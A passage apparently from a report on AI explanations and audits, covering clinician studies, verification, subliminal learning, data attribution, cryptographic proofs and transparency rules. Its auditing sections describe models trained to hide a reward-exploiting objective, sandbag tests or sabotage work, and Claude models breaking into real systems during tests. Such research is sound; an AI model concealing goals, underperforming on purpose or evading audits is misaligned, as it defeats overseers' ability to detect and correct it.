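Much of the disagreement probably comes from the comparison group. Jackson and colleagues studied explanations as one of the factors that might change how well clinicians work with an AI. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted studies that compared an AI with explanations to no AI. In one of their examples of a positive effect, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the last 0.8 points were not significant. When surgeons changed a decision because of the map, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this problem, but the study still helps make explanations look useful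 in their summary. Their total of 23 therefore can't show how often adding an explanation worked better than the AI's advice alone.

The outcomes measured also differ. Some of the imaging studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. Study size matters too. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, whereas 33 of the 51 studies in the imaging review had ten or fewer clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of their studies as having a high risk of bias, and Haag found the largest benefits in such high-risk studies. The medical task probably explains less of the difference, because most of the studies in the broader review also used images or video.

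Both reviews found that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only six of the imaging studies tested safety directly, for example by including wrong advice on purpose. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The two that found a benefit used unusual designs. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. They involved only 10 and 16 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues describe a much larger experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong advice.

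Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and those measures do not show whether anyone made better diagnoses.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

An explanation can also help one clinician and hinder another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians first worked alone, then at least a day later with an AI's estimate. After another break, they worked with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed similar regions in images from the AI's training data.

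The clinicians' average error in estimating age fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates. They normally take measurements instead of judging age by eye, which may have made the task unusually hard for them.

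With the explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another felt they needed no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate, which is closer to asking for an audit than for an explanation.

Nicolson and colleagues could not use clinicians' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit from explanations. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but they gave that opinion only afterwards. Some of the differences between clinicians may be due to chance or practice, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and no group repeated the task without explanations. Still, the results are a reason for caution about laws that rely on explanations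 to support human oversight.

### Explanations that make checking easier

The best evidence for explanations comes from tasks where an explanation makes the answer easier to check than to work out. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the ease of accepting it. If the AI answers a question about a text, and its explanation takes as much effort to follow as the text takes to read, many people will accept the answer without checking it. In their view, earlier experiments often found no benefit because they used tasks like this.

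In five studies, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, a task in which an answer is much easier to check than to find. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. When it was harder, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced it further, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

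Explanations also helped in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), where people used an AI that recognises activities in videos. The AI's answers alone did not significantly improve their performance. With accurate explanations, they were faster and made fewer errors than people who had only the answers. People given inaccurate explanations did worse than those given none.

Language models can make checking easier by linking to their sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column below averages people's accuracy over the model's right and wrong answers.

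| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in following wrong answers.

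Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but didn't click. Because they chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Consistent explanations of wrong answers are therefore more dangerous, while a flaw that readers can see can help them reject the answer.

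These results favour explanations that point a loan officer to something they can look up. If the AI cites a bad credit record, the officer can open the record and see whether it belongs to the applicant. A SHAP value of −7/24 for the record gives the officer nothing comparable to check. But no explanation lets the officer look up whether the applicant would repay, so that forecast remains as hard to check as before.

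### From short experiments to daily work

Few researchers have studied explanations in ordinary professional use. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one tracked clinicians over time. Clinicians in that study followed medical guidelines increasingly closely over two weeks of using an AI. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies of real or nearly real clinical use. In one, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an accurate AI's predictions and heatmaps. In another, diagnosis improved at three medical centres. Neither result shows what the explanations contributed. None of the imaging studies examined whether clinicians tire of reading explanations or lose skill over the years, and data on patient outcomes were absent.

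The laboratory results could understate or overstate how well professionals use explanations. Kim's participants received $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work, and the maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when more is at stake. A professional who is responsible for a patient might therefore use explanations better than these participants did. But a professional may also have a queue of cases and hundreds of similar explanations to read each week.

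Errors are also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a system that a bank or hospital has chosen to use. Someone who sees a wrong answer every second or third time has a reason to stay alert. If the AI is wrong once in 200 cases, an explanation has to help a person notice that error after they have learned to expect correct answers.

Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer within seconds, so they could find out which explanations to distrust. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

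## Proofs and experiments on auditing data, training and weights

A loan officer handles one application at a time, while an auditor can examine thousands of finished loans together, query the model and read its training data. But an audit, like an explanation, may take too long to compute or give false reassurance.

### Three million trials

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses. If it fails with probability p each time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000,000, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995,731 trials, so the auditor needs about three million trials without a failure to have 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. In general, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n at that confidence level.

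A lender that receives 10,000 applications a year would take 300 years to collect three million. An auditor with black-box access can submit three million invented applications much faster, but still needs a way to tell which decisions are wrong. A program can easily check the decisions against a rule such as "never lend more than the legal limit", but nobody can check them against "never refuse someone who would have repaid", because there is no real borrower whose repayment can be observed.

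The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. If the auditor produces three million applications by changing small details in 30,000 real files, they may provide little more evidence than 30,000 trials, which rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000. Results from an economic boom may not hold in a recession, and the auditor must start counting again after the model is updated. If the system behaves differently when it detects a test, the trials don't represent its behavior in use. Even a valid result gives only an average failure rate, so any remaining failures may all affect one small group.

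### Proving a property for every input

A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For a credit model, the property might be that every applicant with an income above £100,000 and no debts scores at least 50.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, deciding whether any input violates such a property is NP-complete. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off. Once the auditor fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a single weighted sum, and standard methods quickly find the worst input. A list of on and off units that leads to a violation is therefore short evidence that anyone can check, which puts the problem in NP. The difficulty is the number of possible lists, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 undecided units.

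As in the museum example, a network can represent a formula built from "and", "or" and "not", so proving that the network never outputs 1 also proves that no inputs make the formula true. Here the inputs can be fractions between 0 and 1, but extra units can exclude those, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A fast verifier could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any given formula of this kind can be true, and so to solve every problem in NP quickly.

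In practice, verifiers first calculate the range of values that each unit can take within the region. This shows that many units are always on or always off there. The verifier then splits the region or an undecided unit into two cases, and repeats until it finds a proof or a violation, or runs out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* how seven such tools did on 25 sets of problems, with a limit of six hours per set on one rented machine. The networks included ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions and has 300 hidden units, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

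The difficulty of verifying a network depends largely on how many units can switch within the region, so the number of weights is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. A typical problem asks whether small changes to one particular image could change its category. A verifier may be able to answer that for a large network but fail on a question about all possible inputs to a much smaller one. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The tools can also be wrong, so the competition awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

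A credit model with a few hundred units may be small enough to verify, but the auditor still has to write the property being verified as a formula. "Changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision" is easy to write this way, but a model could satisfy it and still discriminate by using occupation as a proxy for sex. For a chatbot, nobody knows how to express "gives honest reasons" as a condition on the network's numbers.

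### What a reader of the training data can miss

An auditor who can't prove anything about the model might still read what it learned from. If the data contain no prejudice, it seems reasonable to expect that the model won't learn any from them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

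1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names cats, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also transmitted harmful behaviour in this way.

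They proved a theorem that partly explains it. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some text respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of training the student to copy those outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so a small enough step of imitation on any text, including lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, covers only one small step, and gives no minimum for how much of the trait the student acquires.

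Later experiments show that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4%, but only if the evaluation used the same opening instructions as the training. With no opening instructions, the figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it never appeared for dolphins or in Llama 3.1.

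According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), traits also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with the trait, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Filtering out every favourable mention of dolphins would therefore not have prevented this.

A program may detect a hidden trait in such a dataset even though a person reading it will find nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, in theory, the teacher's instructions can be identified from the data. Its method, SALVE, reliably recovered readable instructions that named the teacher's trait in the standard experiment, and in some settings it did so even when the student had not picked up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*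 (2026) describes another method, which compares the student's internal activity before and after training to bring out the new behaviour. Both methods require a model, so an auditor who receives only the files can't use them.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage without finding the trait. It works when several datasets exist for the same task and only a minority carry the trait. The method keeps the trait from showing in the output but doesn't stop any single dataset from passing it on.

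The most useful record for an auditor may therefore be a list of where each part of the data came from, including which model wrote it, so that the auditor can test that model directly. For example, a lender that trains on applications summarised by a language model should be able to name the model and its version, since reading the summaries might not reveal the model's biases.

### From one output back to its sources

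Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that influenced a given output. An example's influence can in principle be tested by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes. But this takes a complete training run for every example, and chance differences between runs may be larger than the effect of a single example.

Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If a model with weights θ minimises its average error over n examples, removing the example z changes the weights by about

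Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the error on z, which measures how strongly that example influences the weights, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around its minimum. The slope of the output then converts the change in weights into a change in the decision.

For example, suppose a lender's model has a single weight, the average of 100 past borrowers' losses, and predicts that loss, £500, for every loan. One of those borrowers cost the lender £10,000. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss, H is 1 and the slope for that borrower is 500 − 10,000 = −9,500. The formula predicts that removing the borrower will lower the average by £95. The actual drop is £95.96, so the estimate is very close.

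Influence is much harder to calculate for neural networks. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that made the calculation possible for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they still had to compute a slope for each passage they considered. The estimates can also be inaccurate, because training usually stops before the error reaches a minimum and the error surface has many valleys. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks often match actual retraining poorly. They argued that the estimates better predict how the model would change if someone nudged it away from fitting an example while keeping it close to its present state.

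*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data for text that matches its output, without trying to establish what caused the output. The Allen Institute for AI built the system for models whose training data it has published. The system keeps a sorted index of every position in the training text and finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, so even four trillion tokens take only about 42 halvings. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the data, then retrieves and ranks the documents that contain them, all in a few seconds.

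The matches are exact, but they identify the source only if the model copied it closely. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on stretches of seven tokens, but on stretches longer than 15, its score for ranking the true source was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival's. OLMoTrace would also find nothing useful in subliminal learning, because the word "cat" never occurs in the numbers.

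An applicant would gain little from either method. A refusal usually depends slightly on each of thousands of past loans, so an accurate explanation would be a very long list of small influences. Attribution is more useful to an auditor, who could use it to check whether a strange answer came from a single contaminated file.

### Looking for an objective that somebody hid

Researchers can also test the auditors. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a flaw and another team, which isn't told what the flaw is, tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. For instance, if that program wrongly favoured answers that recommended bottled water, the model recommended it. They then trained the model not to reveal this objective.

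Four teams investigated. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Because all three successful teams had both kinds of access, it is unclear from the game how much the weights contributed, and the fourth team's failure may partly be bad luck. The data were also unusually helpful because they included documents that openly described the biases. A company that wanted to hide an objective would be unlikely to leave such documents in the files it gave to an auditor.

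People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same model to an AI investigator, which found the objective in 13% of attempts. The investigator tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%.

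*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

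| Additional tool | Requires access to the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues many varied pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say next, from many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers that begin with words chosen for it, on many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated tester | No | 30.9% |
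| Changes to the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the investigator never used it. The attempt to increase honesty hurt the investigations because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

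How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strictly not to confess. An auditor who does well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore do badly on another, and nobody knows which kind a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

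Two smaller games had opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, asked auditors to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors classified one model correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models, which is still worse than guessing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five models, three of which sabotaged work for Anthropic. The automated auditor alone identified only one of those three. Its summaries averaged over thousands of conversations, which hid the clearest examples of sabotage until the researcher read individual conversations.

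The main difference is that the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, whereas the other game's designers tried hard to defeat the auditors. Together, the games suggest that an audit can catch a developer's mistakes more reliably than it can catch deliberate deception.

### How much access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss too much if they can only query a system. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, look for the internal causes of an answer, and retrain the model to bring out abilities that it doesn't normally show. The paper also calls for access to the code, documentation, data and internal test results, which would help an auditor decide where to look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats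 black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, though some audits need more. Such access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves and exposes less of the company's confidential information.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by training small networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditor's size, how many of a model's layers it could see, and how many queries or examples it had.

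The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but small auditors, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the difference depends only on the model's outputs.

In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Each additional layer the auditor could access gave it more to compare with the reported input, and the layer nearest the input was especially useful when the auditor had enough data.

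The last task was to detect lies by four language models. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The auditor scored 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no internal layers. Access therefore greatly reduced the data needed, though more layers added little. The best scores fell on kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on, from 0.99 to 0.67 for an auditor with full access and all the data.

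Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show that an auditor can find flaws through queries alone when the flaws affect the outputs and nobody is hiding them. They trained models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. For example, a copy might underestimate the risk for a subgroup or treat a known danger as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three misses involved the same copy, which had the smallest reversed effect. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

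The audits also produced many reports of little value. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, though 15% of all checked reports described something that wasn't in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems for models without a planted flaw and 10.0 for models with one. A simple program written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 with no failed reports. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show what it would find without knowing what to look for.

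A lender's auditor could therefore compare refusal rates between groups, or check whether a higher income ever lowers a score, with enough queries and no access to the weights. The weights matter more if the lender might be returning false answers, or if the model behaves well only during tests. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant some flaws that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access.

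### Proving that one secret rule decided every case

A lender may refuse to show anyone its model, arguing that competitors could copy it or applicants could game it. Applicants can't tell whether the lender used the same model for everyone or made an exception for them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes settling this with two cryptographic tools.

The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender combines its rule with a long random number and runs the result through a public scrambling function, which produces a short string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't find a different rule that gives the same string. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender uses them as follows:

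1. Before taking any applications, it publishes the commitment to its rule in a place where everyone sees the same string.
2. When someone applies, it runs the rule on the application and returns the decision.
3. With the decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a rule that matches the published string, and for this application that rule gives this decision."
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the string, the application and the decision. It learns nothing else about the rule.
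5. If a dispute arises, a court can order the lender to hand over the rule and the random number, and can confirm that they produce the published string.

All applicants check their proofs against the same string, and only one rule fits it, so the lender must have used the same rule in every case. If it changed the rule for one person, it couldn't produce a valid proof for that decision.

Such a proof can be short even if the calculation is long. In many modern systems, the lender writes the calculation as a list of equations between hidden numbers and encodes them in polynomials that match only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the check compares them at a point chosen at random from about 10⁷⁶, a false calculation has at most about one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing. The lender also mixes random numbers into the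 polynomials so that nobody can learn anything about the rule from the values it reveals for the check.

### The price of a proof

Making the proof takes far more work than making the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much work it takes to prove that a lender also computed a LIME explanation correctly. Without a proof, the lender could use one model for decisions and a more acceptable-looking one for explanations, or try different settings until the explanation looked harmless.

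ExpProof has the lender commit to the model and fix the LIME settings in advance. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to choose the altered copies of the application, so neither can pick convenient ones. The lender then proves what the model outputs for each copy. A short calculation can confirm that the simple formula is close to the best one, so the lender doesn't have to prove every step of fitting it.

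The test used networks with two layers of 16 units, inputs with 14 to 23 features, and 300 altered copies, and it ran on a server with 64 processors. The researchers also tried BorderLIME, a version of LIME that first looks for a nearby application with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
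| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

An applicant could check the LIME proof on almost any computer. The lender would need about eight days of server time to explain 10,000 decisions, which is practical for loans. But these networks are tiny, and each explanation requires 300 additional runs of the model. Proving a single run takes less computation and is possible for much larger models. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving every answer of a busy chatbot would be impractical, but a bank could prove the runs behind a few disputed refusals.

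### Why the same rule can still be unfair

If the lender commits to the rule "refuse everyone from the northern district" and applies it to every applicant, every proof will pass. The proofs show that the lender applied the rule consistently, but not whether the rule is fair, lawful or sensible. They also don't show that the applicant's data is accurate. If the file wrongly records a bad debt, the lender can still prove that it applied the committed rule to that data.

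A proof about an explanation has a similar gap. Yadav and colleagues point out that ExpProof can't stop a lender from training a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. The applicant would then have a valid proof that the LIME calculation was correct, but the explanation would still be misleading. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the lender trained the model. Such proofs exist, but they only show that the lender followed a stated training procedure on committed data, so somebody still has to judge whether the procedure and the data were acceptable.

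Cryptographers can also prove some fairness properties of a secret model, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates in a given set of cases, but a regulator or a court must first choose the property, the groups and the cases. Kroll's own summary of this work, *Accountable Algorithms*, presents the cryptographic evidence as support for political, legal and social oversight. The commitment helps that oversight even if nobody checks a proof, because a lender that receives a complaint can no longer replace the rule before investigators arrive.

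## Audits and documentation in practice

In the auditing games, researchers decided how much access the auditors got, but in a real audit the company usually decides, and it often also decides whether to have an audit at all. An audit can fail because nobody knows how to check the property in question. It can also fail because the auditor can't get the files, the company gains nothing by releasing them, or no official verifies that a required audit took place. Better rules can help with the last three problems, but not with the lack of a method.

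In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out one of the best-known audits without needing the companies' cooperation. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Within months all three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from two companies not included in the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for this group, which suggests that publicity helped bring about the other companies' improvements.

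### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and logs

An auditor who wants to know how a company made its system usually starts with its documents.

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how someone collected a dataset, what is in it, how they cleaned it, and what it is suitable for | Whether the data match the description, if the data are public |
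| Model card | A model's intended uses, training data, limitations and test results, ideally for separate groups of people | Whether the test results hold up, if outsiders can query the model and get the test data |
| System card | Safety tests, known risks and safeguards for a whole product, such as a chatbot | Whether the product behaves as described, but rarely the internal tests |
| Log | The inputs, outputs and actions of a system in use | What happened in a particular case, if the operator kept the records and hands them over |

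Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with one. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards. Developers fill in both documents themselves and tend to skip the parts that are awkward to disclose. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2024 that, across 32,111 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face, authors filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

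Inspecting the data can reveal what the documents leave out. Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for others. In the same year David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of leading to images of child sexual abuse, and the organisation behind the list withdrew it. Thiel could do this only because the list was public. A company that keeps its training data private avoids such discoveries, so developers can be worse off for publishing theirs.

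Logs are useful only if somebody searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

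### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures how much developers disclose about large general-purpose models. It gives one point for each of 100 items, such as the sources of the training data, the computing power used and the number of users.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
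|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint project), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The average score fell in 2025 partly because the test changed. The researchers added items on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The averages therefore don't show how much any one company changed.

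Training data was a weak point in every edition. In 2023 the companies earned on average about a fifth of the available points for data. In 2024 the overall average rose by 21 points, but most companies still disclosed little about the copyright status of their data, who had labelled it, or how outsiders could access it. In 2025 training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

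Developers withhold information mostly because they have little incentive to publish it. When the researchers asked developers to submit reports for the 2024 edition, each released information on an average of nearly 17 items that it had not made public before, so the companies already had the information. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The large AI companies scored in the middle in 2025. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no reason to aim for a high one.

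A high score doesn't mean that the data are good or that the disclosures are true. A developer gets the point for describing its sources, even if the description would alarm a reader. Even full disclosure would not establish what a model had learned, because the experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that look harmless.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

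Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The central calculation compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and continue to use the tool.

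For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The roughly 95% of employers without a report didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For example, a score falls outside the definition if the employer gives it no more weight than any other criterion and doesn't let it overrule them. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and they don't have to publish that decision. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a report doesn't reveal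 whether the employer has broken the law.

The published audits are hard to interpret too. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and not publish the audit. The published results are therefore likely to look better than those for all tools in use.

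In December 2025, a review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had hardly enforced the law. The responsible city agency relied on complaints to find violations, although applicants who get no notice may never learn that an employer used a hiring tool. It had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right agency. The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

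None of this shows that auditors can't measure bias in hiring tools. A public register would remove much of the ambiguity if every employer had to list the tools it used and explain why it considered any of them exempt. The test would remain narrow, because a tool can have a perfect impact ratio and still choose badly within every group.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most developed plans for approving AI by examining how engineers made it. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers write down what each part must do, then trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain".

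The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, therefore proposed learning assurance. This means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result must meet its requirements and also work on new data and under disturbances. For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, the main steps would be as follows:

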